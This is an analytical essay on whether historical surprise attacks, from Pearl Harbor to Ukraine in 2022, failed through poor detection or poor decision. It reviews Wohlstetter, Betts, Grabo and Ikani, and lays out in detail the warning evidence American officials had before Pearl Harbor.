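# Were Surprise Attacks Failures of Decision or of Detection? The Argument and What It Implies for Warnings About AI

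## How warning of an attack is supposed to work

A surprise attack is one whose victim did not foresee whether, when, where or how it would come well enough to be ready for it. The best-known case is the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Others include the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, the North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1950, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 and the Hamas assault on Israel in October 2023. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) gave the study of such attacks much of its vocabulary. Scholars have argued ever since about whether the fault usually lies with the people who gather and interpret information about an enemy or with the leaders who receive their warnings. Work is divided in a similar way in public health and, more recently, in the oversight of advanced AI systems, where some people watch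 for dangers and others have the power to act on them.

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, defines surprise as a victim's failure to appreciate "whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike", a definition that Arnold quotes and then widens in *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*. A victim can be right about some of these questions and wrong about others, so surprise is a matter of degree. Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, gives the example of the Normandy landings in *Strategic Warning*. The Germans fully expected an Allied invasion of France in 1944 and potentially had hours of notice that the fleet was coming, yet the landings still surprised them. The surprise to South Korea and the United States in June 1950 was closer to complete. American commanders had not expected an invasion at all, and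 the South Koreans had not alerted their forces, though they had often voiced fears of one. Arnold argues that the degree of surprise can vary even within a single episode. The Soviet missiles in Cuba surprised American policymakers in 1962, but the surprise would have been greater if the missiles had become operational before US intelligence found them, and greater still if Khrushchev had unveiled them in public first.

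"Strategic surprise" is a looser term than "surprise attack." Arnold extends it to upheavals that nobody staged to surprise anyone, such as the Iranian revolution of 1979. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) includes unexpected attacks, new weapons and unconventional tactics, and *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) includes threats that build slowly. A surprise attack, by contrast, always has an attacker, who usually gains by concealment.

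A state can also know a great deal and still be surprised because it is not ready. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling counted as surprise the dangers that each official assumes a colleague is handling, along with procrastination and delays caused by quarrels inside a government.

### Indicators, warnings and noise

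During the Berlin blockade and the other Cold War crises of the late 1940s, American analysts began to list the things a state might do before going to war, such as mobilising reserves, moving units from their home stations to forward positions, or requisitioning transport for the army. Each item is an indicator, an observable sign that an attack may be coming. The field hospitals that Russia set up near the Ukrainian border in February 2022 are an example. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo uses "indication" only for the actual sighting of a listed activity, and she stresses that it only suggests what may follow. Military indicators tend to be more useful than political ones in a crisis, because a large deployment is hard to conceal, while a government needs to take few political steps before it attacks and can easily use diplomacy to deceive.

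Warnings come in two main kinds. Strategic warning is notice that a threat is growing, without the time, place or method. Tactical warning is specific, near-term notice of when, where or how the attack will come. Japan had only strategic warning of the Soviet attack in the summer of 1945. Japanese observers watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months and correctly concluded that an attack could come at any time after 1 August, but they had no immediate notice before it came on the night of 8–9 August.

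Writers define strategic and tactical warning differently. Grabo distinguishes them by how much time they leave to respond. Strategic warning arrives early enough for countermeasures, while tactical warning arrives when the attack is under way or the forces are beyond recall. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, adds a middle stage, operational warning, and uses Ukraine as an example. The strategic warning came three months ahead, when American and British intelligence services told their governments of a coming Russian attack. Mass troop movements toward the border then gave operational warning, and field hospitals gave tactical warning days before the first bombardment.

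Grabo argued at length against the belief, which that orderly sequence encourages, that evidence gets better as an attack approaches. Large deployments and stockpiling, the most visible preparations, often start weeks or months ahead. The final preparations (staff conferences, the issue of ammunition, final orders) leave little trace, and there may even be an apparent lull. Many attacks also miss their planned date. In a study of 162 planned attacks that Grabo cites, about 44 per cent were late, 5 per cent were early and 51 per cent kept to schedule. An analyst can therefore correctly identify the planned date and still be wrong about when the attack will come.

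Wohlstetter supplied the terms signal and noise. A signal is evidence that points to an adversary's action or intention, and noise is the irrelevant or inconsistent evidence around it. In the days before the 1973 war, the extra infantry brigades moving toward the Suez Canal were a signal, and Egypt's public notice that it had released 20,000 reservists was deliberate noise. Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise whose scheme Arnold summarises, traced noise to the enemy, to the state of world affairs, and to the victim's own assumptions, which he called self-generated noise.

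### The links of the chain

Copple reports a scheme by the strategist Thomas Mahnken that divides the path from an enemy's move to a useful response into four steps:

1. The enemy does something, which the victim's intelligence services either observe or miss.
2. Analysts interpret what the services have collected, rightly or wrongly.
3. Decision-makers see the interpretation and choose whether to act.
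4. Those who act do the right thing or the wrong one.

Between steps 2 and 3 lies delivery, which deserves a place of its own because it fails in its own way.

Intelligence collection fails when the enemy hides well, and also when nobody looks hard. American collection on North Korea was thin before June 1950. According to Grabo, this was because officials did not expect an invasion and so put little effort into looking for signs of one.

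In 1973 Israel had plenty of reports. Its intelligence officers interpreted them using an informal checklist called "the Concept". They assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range air power and enough Scud missiles to prevent a deep Israeli counterattack. So Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, watched Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign. Egypt had dropped its plan to open with one and intended to send ground forces across the Israeli defensive line on the canal, under cover of an exercise it had staged every year since the late 1960s. In Copple's view, the Israelis failed at both of the first two steps, because they looked for the wrong actions and misread the ones they saw.

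A warning can fail to get through even when the analysis behind it is right. In *Beyond the Binary*, Nikki Ikani (2025) gives the example of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the body that runs the US Democratic Party. By the summer of 2015, American agencies knew that Russian hackers were inside its network. That September, the FBI agent on the case rang the DNC switchboard and was put through to a general help desk. An employee who later took his call doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a mild memo. The DNC did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails the following month. Delay also makes warnings less useful, because defences take time to mobilise. Ikani borrows the idea of a critical point after which warnings yield diminishing returns from James Wirtz, who studied the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam.

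A warning must convince the leader who receives it. In Grabo's account, the leader must know that he has been warned and trust those who warn him enough to act. This willingness to believe a warning and act on it is called receptivity. In early 2022, French and German leaders received American warnings about Ukraine but did not believe them. Ikani notes that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road, so the disbelief was not confined to politicians.

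The last link is the response. American forces in the Philippines learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor nine hours before Japanese aircraft reached them, but their planes were still lined up wingtip to wingtip when the attackers arrived. Arnold blames the time a bureaucracy needs to change its procedures. Sometimes no response would be enough. Grabo doubts that any amount of warning would have changed the military outcome when Soviet forces entered Czechoslovakia in 1968.

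The chain is fragile because it has five links. If each link held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 59 per cent of the time. Real links are not independent. In Korea, for example, analysts' disbelief had already deprived intelligence collection of resources.

### Grading a warning

When the chain breaks, commentators speak of a "warning failure". Ikani objects that the phrase does not identify where the chain broke, and she replaces the verdict with three scores. The analytical score measures how accurate and timely the understanding of the threat was. The process score measures how well the warning reached the people who needed it, and the political score measures how receptive they were. Each has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure and complete failure. For the political score, full success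 means decision-makers received the warning, accepted it and considered action while there was time to avert, mitigate or deter the threat. Complete failure means they did not understand the warning, had no options, or could not agree on one.

Ikani applied the grades to three cases:

| Case | Analysis | Process | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
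| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, 2014 (EU warnings) | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

People commonly call all three warning failures, but they call for different repairs. British planners had rated the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three, so the country had prepared for the wrong disease. At the DNC, a correct finding took months to reach anyone in charge, a problem better forecasting would not have fixed. Over Crimea, the EU consulate in Sevastopol reported Russian troop movements, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their colleagues in the Foreign Affairs Council, the EU's main forum for foreign policy, but many of them dismissed the two ministers as hawks.

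"Success" is equally ambiguous. Ikani's scale measures only how a warning is handled. She therefore counts the American warnings before February 2022 as a success, because the Biden administration accepted them, even though Russia invaded.

The scores are Ikani's own reading of 23 public records, and she chose the cases to illustrate the method. They show that a warning can succeed on one of the three dimensions and fail on another, but not how often each one fails. Ikani allows that a receptive government may dismiss a warning "on substance", yet her top political grade requires acceptance, so a leader who weighs a true warning carefully and rejects it in good faith has no obvious place on the scale. Many of the disputed historical cases are of that sort.

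### Where detection ends and decision begins

A workable rule is that detection covers collection, analysis and delivery of a warning to a person or body with authority to respond, and decision begins once they have received it. By this rule, Zeira's misreading of Egypt was a failure of detection, and so was the telephone call that ended at a help desk, since nobody there could order a response. The EU's handling of Crimea was mainly a failure of decision. Betts draws the line in roughly the same place in *Surprise Attack* when he blames political leaders who disbelieve warnings rather than services that fail to give them.

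Others draw the line between detection and decision elsewhere. Betts, quoted in an E-International Relations essay, says that collectors of raw information have seldom made the crucial mistakes, analysts have made them occasionally, and decision-makers have made them most often. But Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, also draws a two-way contrast between leaders' psychology and analysts' failures "to detect relevant data", which leaves out analysts who had the data and misread them. In the introduction to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), Robert Zarate writes that decision-makers and analysts together failed to pick out the signals before Pearl Harbor.

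Grabo reports that most historians and observers of intelligence blame most warning failures on faulty analysis rather than poor collection. If detection includes analysis, then by her account most warning failures are failures of detection. If detection means only collection, the same cases are failures to use information already in hand, and they count as failures of decision, along with cases in which leaders ignored what their intelligence services told them. Historical evidence cannot settle this part of the dispute, because it depends on how detection is defined.

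Betts would resist any clean line between failures of detection and failures of decision. He holds that analysis and decision interact rather than follow one another, and so calls intelligence failure "inseparable from policy failure". Grabo, writing from the analyst's side, gives reasons to agree. Analysts who do not know what their own government is doing may mistake an enemy's defensive alert for an offensive one, and a senior official who asks for minority views can draw out opinions that desk officers, however diligent, would not get to the top. Drawing the line at receipt of a warning is compatible with all of this. It sorts cases by whether someone able to respond had a warning in time, which documents can often establish, and leaves open why the warning was missing. Korea in 1950 counts as a failure of detection under that rule, even though collection was thin partly because the people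 who would have had to respond did not expect a war.

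## The thesis that leaders were warned and did not act

Arnold recounts that fear of a surprise nuclear attack drew scholars to this subject during the Cold War. *The study of surprise attacks*, a survey of the field, describes researchers who were baffled that nations repeatedly failed to respond adequately to warnings, and who turned to Pearl Harbor and Korea for an explanation. One explanation, the decision-failure thesis, is that most surprise attacks succeeded because leaders did not respond to the warnings they received, rather than because signs were missing. Betts gave this thesis its fullest statement between 1978 and 1982. Several writers usually cited with him held different views.

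### What the main authors claimed

People often misread Wohlstetter. When she published in 1962, Americans had been arguing for two decades over whether the commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, had been criminally negligent, or whether President Roosevelt had plotted to let Japan attack Pearl Harbor. She accepted neither explanation. She reconstructed the intelligence as officials had seen it before the attack. American codebreakers could read top-secret Japanese messages, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. But the evidence was spread across several agencies, and nobody had put it together. Some of it was hard to pick out among signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, some moved slowly through the bureaucracy, and secrecy rules kept some from people who needed it.

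Wohlstetter's explanation therefore rests on ambiguous evidence and wrong expectations. In a later paper comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, which SKMurphy excerpts, she wrote that it is hard to hear a signal when you are listening for the wrong one. She also warned that after an attack the true signals stand out, while most historians' accounts lose the confusion that surrounded them. Schelling similarly wrote in his foreword that few governments had been more expectant, but "we just expected wrong", and he blamed strategic analysis more than warning. He argued that planners regard a contingency they have never considered as strange, assume that strange things are improbable, and then ignore it. Leaders and analysts made this mistake together. Neither Wohlstetter nor Schelling describes a leader who had a clear warning and set it aside.

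Yet a New York Review of Books article counts Wohlstetter in the "orthodox school" that holds Kimmel and Short at fault. Her wording may have encouraged misreadings. She wrote that the United States failed to anticipate the attack, despite having the relevant material, because it had so much irrelevant material as well. Quoting this without the reason makes her seem to blame the commanders. She also called the problem of warning "inseparable from the problem of decision", which sounds like Betts's argument. In context, she was arguing that leaders should prepare a range of responses suited to ambiguous information because they will not have certainty.

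Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, shifted attention to the attacker. His *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) examines the German invasion of the Soviet Union, of which Moscow had dozens of warnings. According to Avi Shlaim's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976), Wohlstetter traced surprise mainly to ambiguous information, while Whaley traced it mainly to deception. In Whaley's model, a leader may receive every report and still go wrong because the enemy has supplied a convincing false explanation for all of them. Collecting more reports may not help him, since the enemy has planted some of them. Shlaim thought the official Israeli inquiry into the 1973 war had paid too little attention to Arab deception and to the many misleading signs.

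Handel studied the same war in 1976 and 1977 and concluded that surprise was almost inevitable. He based this partly on the paradox that the more reckless an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the safer it becomes for the attacker. He later judged that decades of research had done almost nothing to improve practical warning. He thought the victims had made real mistakes, but he did not expect better officials to avoid such mistakes.

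Betts went further than any of these writers in blaming leaders. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he wrote that decision-makers made the crucial mistakes most often, traced failures of attack warning mainly to leaders' psychology, and observed that authorities "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". The E-International Relations essay lists his three causes of intelligence failure: the public remembers disasters and overlooks daily successes, warnings get stuck or fail to persuade on their way up, and both analysts and policymakers discount evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Betts considered the last cause the most important and the hardest to cure, and he thought policymakers' preconceptions mattered most. Even so, according to the essay, he explains Pearl Harbor partly by evidence that moved too slowly through the levels of management to reach policymakers in time, which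 is a failure to deliver a warning rather than a leader's decision to dismiss one.

In 1980 Betts wrote that most major wars since 1939 had begun with surprise attacks, and that the victims had usually had substantial evidence of what was coming. He argued that scholars in his field had nevertheless concentrated on warning and on better intelligence collection, and had neglected the harder problem of getting political leaders to respond to ample warning. He also criticised them for treating surprise as all or nothing and for building theories on single cases.

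Betts's *Surprise Attack* (1982) compared several mid-century cases. According to the publisher's summary, the stories of Pearl Harbor, Korea and three Arab-Israeli conflicts are full of missed chances to react to "unmistakable warnings". Wohlstetter had already shown at length how capable people could mistake the warnings before Pearl Harbor. Both writers accept that the evidence existed but disagree about how clear it was to the people who had it, and the decision-failure thesis depends on that clarity.

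In 1988 the Israeli scholar Ephraim Kam published a book, also called *Surprise Attack*, that compared eleven attacks from the victim's point of view, from the German invasion of Denmark and Norway in 1940 to the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973. Kam thought that predicting a war was harder than any other strategic estimate, because errors of judgement, organisational obstacles, and political and military pressures feed into one another. Itai Shapira's *Early Warning Revisited* lists Kam's three dimensions of surprise: the event departs from what the victim expected, the victim has prepared poorly for it (especially for its time and place), and the victim is not ready to respond. Kam therefore spreads responsibility along the whole chain from collection to response, while Betts places most of it near the end.

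Avner Barnea (2025), writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), describes how the field changed after Wohlstetter. Early researchers blamed a lack of information, but later studies of the German invasion of 1941, the Chinese attack in Korea and the 1973 war found that reliable warning intelligence had existed and that people had misinterpreted it. The phrase "the warnings were there" could therefore describe a mistake by either analysts or leaders.

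The thesis still has defenders. In a 2026 essay for The Cipher Brief, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer who now leads intelligence at a large company describes a "Warning Paradox," in which intelligence services correctly foresee an event but institutions fail to act before it happens. "The bottleneck is rarely analytical," the officer writes. The main example is the invasion of Ukraine. American agencies predicted the invasion and its timing and published much of what they knew, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow. But governments did not impose their heaviest sanctions or greatly increase lethal aid until Russian forces had crossed the border.

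The officer offers three explanations. A policymaker who acts on a false warning faces visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one spreads across the institution. Many leaders have little training in turning a probability into a plan. And because the analyst's job ends with the warning and the policymaker's begins with a decision, nobody is responsible for turning one into the other. These causes are more institutional than the ones Betts stressed, and it is easier to imagine fixing them.

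### Three claims that share one thesis

The officer extends the paradox to the American briefing of August 2001 about Osama bin Laden, Crimea in 2014, COVID-19, the Afghan collapse of 2021 and the Hamas attack of October 2023. These cases do not all support the same claim. When someone says that the victims of a surprise had been warned, they may mean any of the following:

1. Signs of the attack existed somewhere in the victim's system.
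2. A correct warning reached leaders who could respond.
3. Leaders had a warning that justified action, and they did not act.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and only claim 3 describes a decision failure in the strict sense.

In the case of the October 2023 attack, claim 1 is easily mistaken for claim 3. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, found that Israeli military intelligence had both strategic and tactical warning of a large Hamas attack, and that junior analysts and border sentries repeatedly raised the alarm and were ignored. But by Copple's account, the officials who had dismissed the Hamas attack plan as "aspirational" fourteen months earlier worked in Unit 8200, part of military intelligence. These facts show that signs existed and that intelligence officers misjudged them, but not that the cabinet received a warning and rejected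 it. COVID-19 is also a doubtful example for the officer, at least in Britain, where Ikani judged the analysis itself a significant failure.

The case of 2001 comes closer to claim 2. According to the 9/11 Commission, as cited in the E-International Relations essay, Presidents Clinton and Bush and their senior advisers all knew of the threat from bin Laden. Classified reports between 1998 and 2001 described his ambitions, including possible attacks on New York and Washington and the use of hijackings. But another contributor to The Cipher Brief points out that the CIA, though convinced in the summer of 2001 that a big attack was coming, lacked hard data on its timing, method and specific target.

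Whether that warning justified action depends on the action. It would hardly have justified grounding every airliner for the summer, but it may well have justified tighter airline security and an alert to domestic agencies. The government had taken those steps before the millennium celebrations and did not repeat them in 2001. So anyone who asserts claim 3 has to name the measure leaders should have taken.

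Ukraine meets claim 2 more clearly than any other case on the officer's list, since the warning was early, specific and public. Claim 3 is open to dispute even there. The Biden administration argued at the time that imposing sanctions early would waste their value as a threat. Anyone who accepts that argument will see part of the delay as a policy that failed to deter Russia rather than a failure to listen.

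### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the case for the decision-failure thesis runs as follows:

1. Signs of the attack were available to the victim beforehand.
2. A warning drawn from those signs reached leaders who had the authority and the time to respond.
3. Given what the warning said and what a response would have cost, those leaders were wrong not to act.
4. Premises 1 to 3 are all true of most surprise attacks.
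5. Therefore most surprise attacks were failures of decision.

Historians can test premise 1 against archives, but Wohlstetter cautioned that a researcher who knows the outcome will find signs that nobody could have picked out at the time. They can also test premise 2, at least where the records survive.

Premise 3 is a judgement about what leaders should have done with the information they had. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists reasons why leaders are surprised despite a warning. The warning may come too early. Leaders may consider the event improbable, be busy with more immediate threats, or have cognitive biases. They may also ignore experts out of hubris or because a danger does not fit their agenda. A leader who ignores a true warning because it is inconvenient has plainly failed, but one who gives priority to a more urgent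 danger may have chosen well and been unlucky.

The low probability of an attack also does not show that a leader was right to wait. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies a formal model to Pearl Harbor and treats warning as a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. The probability of each possible attack was fairly low, but the potential consequences were severe. A commander could have been correct that a raid on Hawaii was improbable and still wrong not to prepare for one. So Betts's word "disbelief" does not quite establish premise 3. The critic has to show that the benefits of preparing outweighed the drawbacks at the probability the leader ought to have assigned.

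The word "most" matters in premise 4 because each of the first three premises could be true of most cases while all three together are true of only a minority. Suppose signs existed in 90 per cent of surprise attacks, a warning reached leaders in 70 per cent of those, and inaction was a mistake in 60 per cent of the cases where leaders were warned. Only about 38 per cent of the attacks would then be failures of decision. These percentages are invented, but they show why listing cases in which signs existed cannot establish the thesis, however many cases there are.

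Many people also want to draw a conclusion about money and effort: governments should spend less on detecting attacks and more on making leaders respond. That requires a further premise:

6. An extra dollar spent on how leaders receive and answer warnings would prevent more harm than the same dollar spent on detection.

Premise 6 does not follow from the others, because the largest cause of a problem may also be the hardest to change. Betts's own work illustrates this. If leaders' psychology causes most failures, and busy leaders have neither the time nor the inclination to examine their own assumptions, spending on leaders may achieve little. He is equally doubtful about improving analysis instead. According to a CIA review, his later book *Enemies of Intelligence* criticises the idea that better analytic procedures can prevent failures. His 1982 recommendation avoided choosing between the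 two. He argued that since NATO could not afford more forces than it needed, it had to make sure it could use the forces it had when required.

Writers working from much the same historical record make quite different recommendations, mainly because they disagree about what can be improved. Barnea wants Israel to study American and British intelligence reforms and adopt what fits. The Israeli war scholar Azar Gat (2024), in INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, wants a minimum defence that would prevent a catastrophe even if no warning came. The former officer in The Cipher Brief wants a named official responsible for turning warnings into action, rehearsals for decision-makers, and protection for people who act prudently on a warning that proves wrong. Ariel Levite and Erik Dahl, who studied attacks that victims foresaw, give reasons to think that leaders do act on precise warnings, which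 would favour improving detection.

### Two questions for classifying a case

A case can be sorted by asking what would have happened if one thing had been different:

- Would a different leader with the same information have acted?
- Would the same leader with better information have acted?

The answers give four possibilities.

| | Same leader, better information: acts | Same leader, better information: does not act |
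|---|---|---|
| **Different leader, same information: acts** | Either change would have worked | Failure of decision |
| **Different leader, same information: does not act** | Failure of detection | Neither change would have worked |

Both questions need limits, or the answer will always be yes. A leader who mobilised at every rumour would have been ready in October 1973, but he would also have exhausted his army by then. The different leader should therefore be a competent one who faces the same costs and would not have responded to every earlier false alarm. Almost anyone would act on a copy of the enemy's final orders, so better information has to mean information that the victim's intelligence services could realistically have obtained at the time.

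A surprise attack can be a failure of both decision and detection. Suppose a prime minister will call up the reserves only if she thinks war is at least 50 per cent likely, and the reports she has seen put her estimate at 30 per cent. A colleague willing to mobilise at 20 per cent would have acted on the same reports. She would also have acted if a well-placed agent had raised her estimate to 60 per cent. Commentators who have shown that one of these changes would have prevented the surprise often write as if they had ruled out the other.

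On the eve of the 1973 war, Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of the Egyptian president, told Israel that an attack was coming, and Israel went on alert and began to mobilise. Its leaders acted when they got better information, but it came too late. A different cabinet might have acted sooner, but it would have had to overrule its own intelligence service. Betts notes that the failure came largely from disregarding indicators that contradicted finished intelligence, which played down the possibility of war. For full mobilisation, then, the evidence for a failure of detection is stronger than the evidence for a failure of decision. The leaders did better on smaller measures. According to Gat, Israel increased its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177 in the days before the war, even though its intelligence service did not expect an attack, and he credits that step with helping to save the front.

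The 2001 attacks allow a rough natural comparison, because two administrations received warnings about bin Laden and neither adopted a policy that removed the threat. That counts somewhat against the idea that a different president would have acted, although the two presidents faced different political pressures and Bush had been in office for less than eight months. It is also unclear how much better information would have helped. The political scientist Stephen Marrin, whose work the E-International Relations essay discusses, argues that leaders often ignore intelligence analysis because they make their own assessments and already know the issues well. If he is right, another report on bin Laden's intentions would have changed little, though a report that named the flights would surely have changed a great deal.

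The intelligence team at the former officer's own company predicted the start of the invasion of Ukraine to within a day, and the company's executives moved staff in time. So some leaders do act on a warning of that quality. The example is weaker evidence of what a different president or chancellor would have done, since relocating employees costs far less than arming a country or cutting off trade with Russia.

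Gat lists thirteen wars that opened with an attempted surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and finds that the surprise succeeded every time. He argues that cognitive bias, closed minds and groupthink therefore cannot explain the results, because the results do not vary with them, but a bias that nearly all leaders share could explain why nearly all of them are surprised. His list does cast doubt on the hope that choosing a better leader would help, since the victims included dictators and elected governments, and both experienced and inexperienced commanders. However, the list omits any attacks that the attacker cancelled because the victim looked ready.

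When either change would have worked, the choice depends on the difficulty, expense and side effects of each. In 1973, a second agent as well placed as Marwan might have given Israel days of warning instead of hours, but such agents are very hard to find. Israel could instead have told its army to call up some reserves whenever Egypt massed troops on the canal, whatever the analysts thought. That would have been easier to arrange, but Israel would have had to pay for a call-up even in years when Egypt was only holding an exercise.

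## Whether the signs were there: Pearl Harbor

The first premise of the decision-failure thesis is that signs of the attack were available to the victim beforehand. By late November 1941, American officials in Washington, Hawaii and Manila knew that war with Japan was close. For Pearl Harbor, the premise depends on whether any of the evidence also pointed to a time or to Hawaii.

Admiral Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Short commanded the army forces in Hawaii, whose main task was to protect the fleet in harbour. Commander Joseph Rochefort ran the navy's radio intelligence unit there, and Edwin Layton was Kimmel's intelligence officer. In Washington, Admiral Harold Stark was Chief of Naval Operations and General George Marshall was the army's Chief of Staff.

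### The evidence, date by date

On 27 January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported a rumour from the Peruvian minister there that Japan planned a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble broke out with the United States. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, the Americans lacked the intelligence sources in Japan to investigate it. Naval intelligence passed the rumour to Kimmel and told him that it did not believe the rumour. Yet the idea of a raid was not outlandish, because the fleet had rehearsed an air attack on Pearl Harbor in its annual exercises since 1928 (Correll 2016, *Air Force Magazine*).

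In 1940, American codebreakers solved Purple, the cipher machine Japan used for its most important diplomatic messages. The translations, known as Magic, gave Washington a close view of Japan's negotiating position and growing hostility, but they contained nothing about the movements of the Japanese fleet. After July 1941, Washington stopped sending Magic to Hawaii, partly to keep the codebreaking secret.

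In early October, Washington read a message in which Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to report the exact positions of ships in particular parts of Pearl Harbor. It became known as the "bomb plot" message, because the answers would let a planner lay a grid over the anchorage. The navy's head of war plans kept it within his own office. Kimmel later complained that it strongly implied an air attack, and Correll thinks he had a point. But Parker points out in *A New View of Pearl Harbor* that Tokyo was also collecting information about ships and aircraft in Panama and Manila and on the American west coast. An analyst could have taken the request for unusually detailed but ordinary espionage.

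On 24 November Stark warned his Pacific commanders that Japan might make an aggressive move in any direction, including against the Philippines or Guam. Three days later he sent Kimmel a message that began "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." He expected Japan to move within the next few days and predicted, from the number and equipment of its troops, a landing in the Philippines, on the Thai or Kra peninsula, or possibly in Borneo. Marshall told Short on the same day that hostile action was possible at any moment. Stobie (2007), in *More to the Story*, argues that historians have given this warning too little credit. Japan attacked the Philippines, Thailand and Malaya on the first day of the war and Borneo about a week later. Stark was right about every place he named, but he did not name Hawaii, and a commander there could reasonably read the list as a reason to expect an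 attack elsewhere.

On 1 December the Japanese navy changed its call signs, the codes that identify a ship or headquarters on the radio, for the second time in a month. Layton and Rochefort concluded that it was preparing for large-scale operations. The next day Layton's summary reported a "complete blank" on the aircraft carriers. Daily reports reproduced in *Catching the Fox Unaware* by Hanyok (2008), a former historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), suggest that American intelligence still thought the carriers were in or near Japan, although many accounts treat the "lost carriers" as a missed warning and Correll writes that Kimmel and Short knew the main carrier force had left home waters. Rochefort's unit placed the carriers at the Japanese port of Sasebo on 3 December and near Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 4 and 5 December. About three hours before the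 attack, the secretaries of state, war and the navy met in Washington with a report that put all six carriers of the attacking force in Japanese ports. Kimmel testified that there had been seven similar periods of uncertainty in the previous six months.

Between 3 and 6 December, Washington and Hawaii learned that Tokyo had told its embassies and consulates to destroy most of their codes and burn their secret papers. Governments do this when they expect to lose their embassies, so the order was strong evidence of war within days, though it did not show where Japan would attack.

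On 6 and 7 December, codebreakers in Washington decoded a fourteen-part Japanese message that broke off negotiations. Tokyo told its embassy to deliver it at 1 p.m. Washington time on 7 December, which was 7.30 in the morning in Hawaii and the middle of the night in Manila. An officer who wondered why the hour mattered might have looked for places where it would be early morning, but the text did not mention an attack. Marshall sent another warning, which Short received after the raid.

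At 7.02 that morning, a radar operator on the north shore of Oahu picked up aircraft 136 miles to the north. Short had limited the radar to 4 to 7 a.m., but the operator had kept it on for practice. The few people on duty at the army's information centre assumed that he was mistaken. American B-17 bombers were due in from California, which could have explained the sighting. The attack began at 7.55.

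| Evidence | Who had it | War? | Time? | Hawaii? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew's rumour, January | Washington, Kimmel | Only if relations broke down | No | Yes |
| "Bomb plot" message, October | Washington | Weakly | No | Yes |
| War warnings, 27 November | Washington, Kimmel, Short | Yes | Within days | No |
| Silence of the carriers, early December | Washington, Kimmel | Weakly | No | No |
| Destruction of codes, 3–6 December | Washington, Kimmel, Short | Yes | Within days | No |
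| Fourteen-part message, 6–7 December | Washington | Yes | An exact hour | Only by inference |
| Radar contact, 7 December | Army in Hawaii | Yes, if read correctly | Yes | Yes |

Before the morning of the attack, only two items pointed clearly to Hawaii. They were more than eight months apart, and Kimmel saw only the one that naval intelligence had told him to disregard.

### Noise, secrecy and deception

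Wohlstetter described the attack as one "presaged by a mass and variety of signals" that nevertheless surprised its victims completely. Much of the noise that hid those signals was accurate information. From July 1941, Rochefort's unit told Kimmel almost daily about Japanese ships and aircraft gathering for an advance to the south, which did take place. True evidence of one attack distracted attention from another. Such evidence is harder to guard against than rumour because a good analyst has good reason to trust it.

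The same reports had referred to forthcoming "hostile actions" for months. The army in Hawaii went on full alert in June 1940, and nothing happened. On 30 November 1941 the Honolulu Advertiser ran the headline "Japanese May Strike Over Weekend", and that weekend also passed quietly. By the weekend of the attack, officers in Hawaii had heard many warnings that came to nothing.

Secrecy kept people from putting the evidence together. Washington had good reason to limit the circulation of Magic, since Japan would have changed its ciphers if it had learned that Americans could read them. But Washington also withheld the bomb plot message from Kimmel, even though it was about his own ships. In Hawaii, Kimmel did not tell Short that the carriers had fallen silent. Slow mail made the problem worse, because reports from the Pacific stations took about two weeks to reach Washington.

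Sharing more might not have helped. Station HYPO (2018) quotes Rochefort's testimony that having a Purple machine at Pearl Harbor "would not have materially altered any decisions or actions" there. He was close to Kimmel's staff and had no obvious motive to excuse Washington, so his opinion carries some weight. But it applies to the diplomatic traffic as a whole, and the item most likely to have changed a commander's mind was the bomb plot message, which came from the consular traffic.

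The Japanese navy also worked hard to mislead American radio listeners. In July 1941 a Japanese carrier broke radio silence near Formosa, and Japanese officers learned that a British station in Hong Kong had located it. For the Hawaiian operation, crews disabled their transmitters, in some cases by slipping paper between the contacts of the Morse keys. Tokyo sent the fleet its orders by one-way broadcast, so the ships never had to reply. Since the Americans might have noticed a sudden silence, the navy sent some of the carriers' regular radio operators ashore in Japan to transmit dummy messages under the old call signs. American listeners could recognise an operator by his "fist", the way he tapped out Morse. When they heard a familiar fist using the call sign of the carrier *Akagi*, they concluded that the ship was in Japan.

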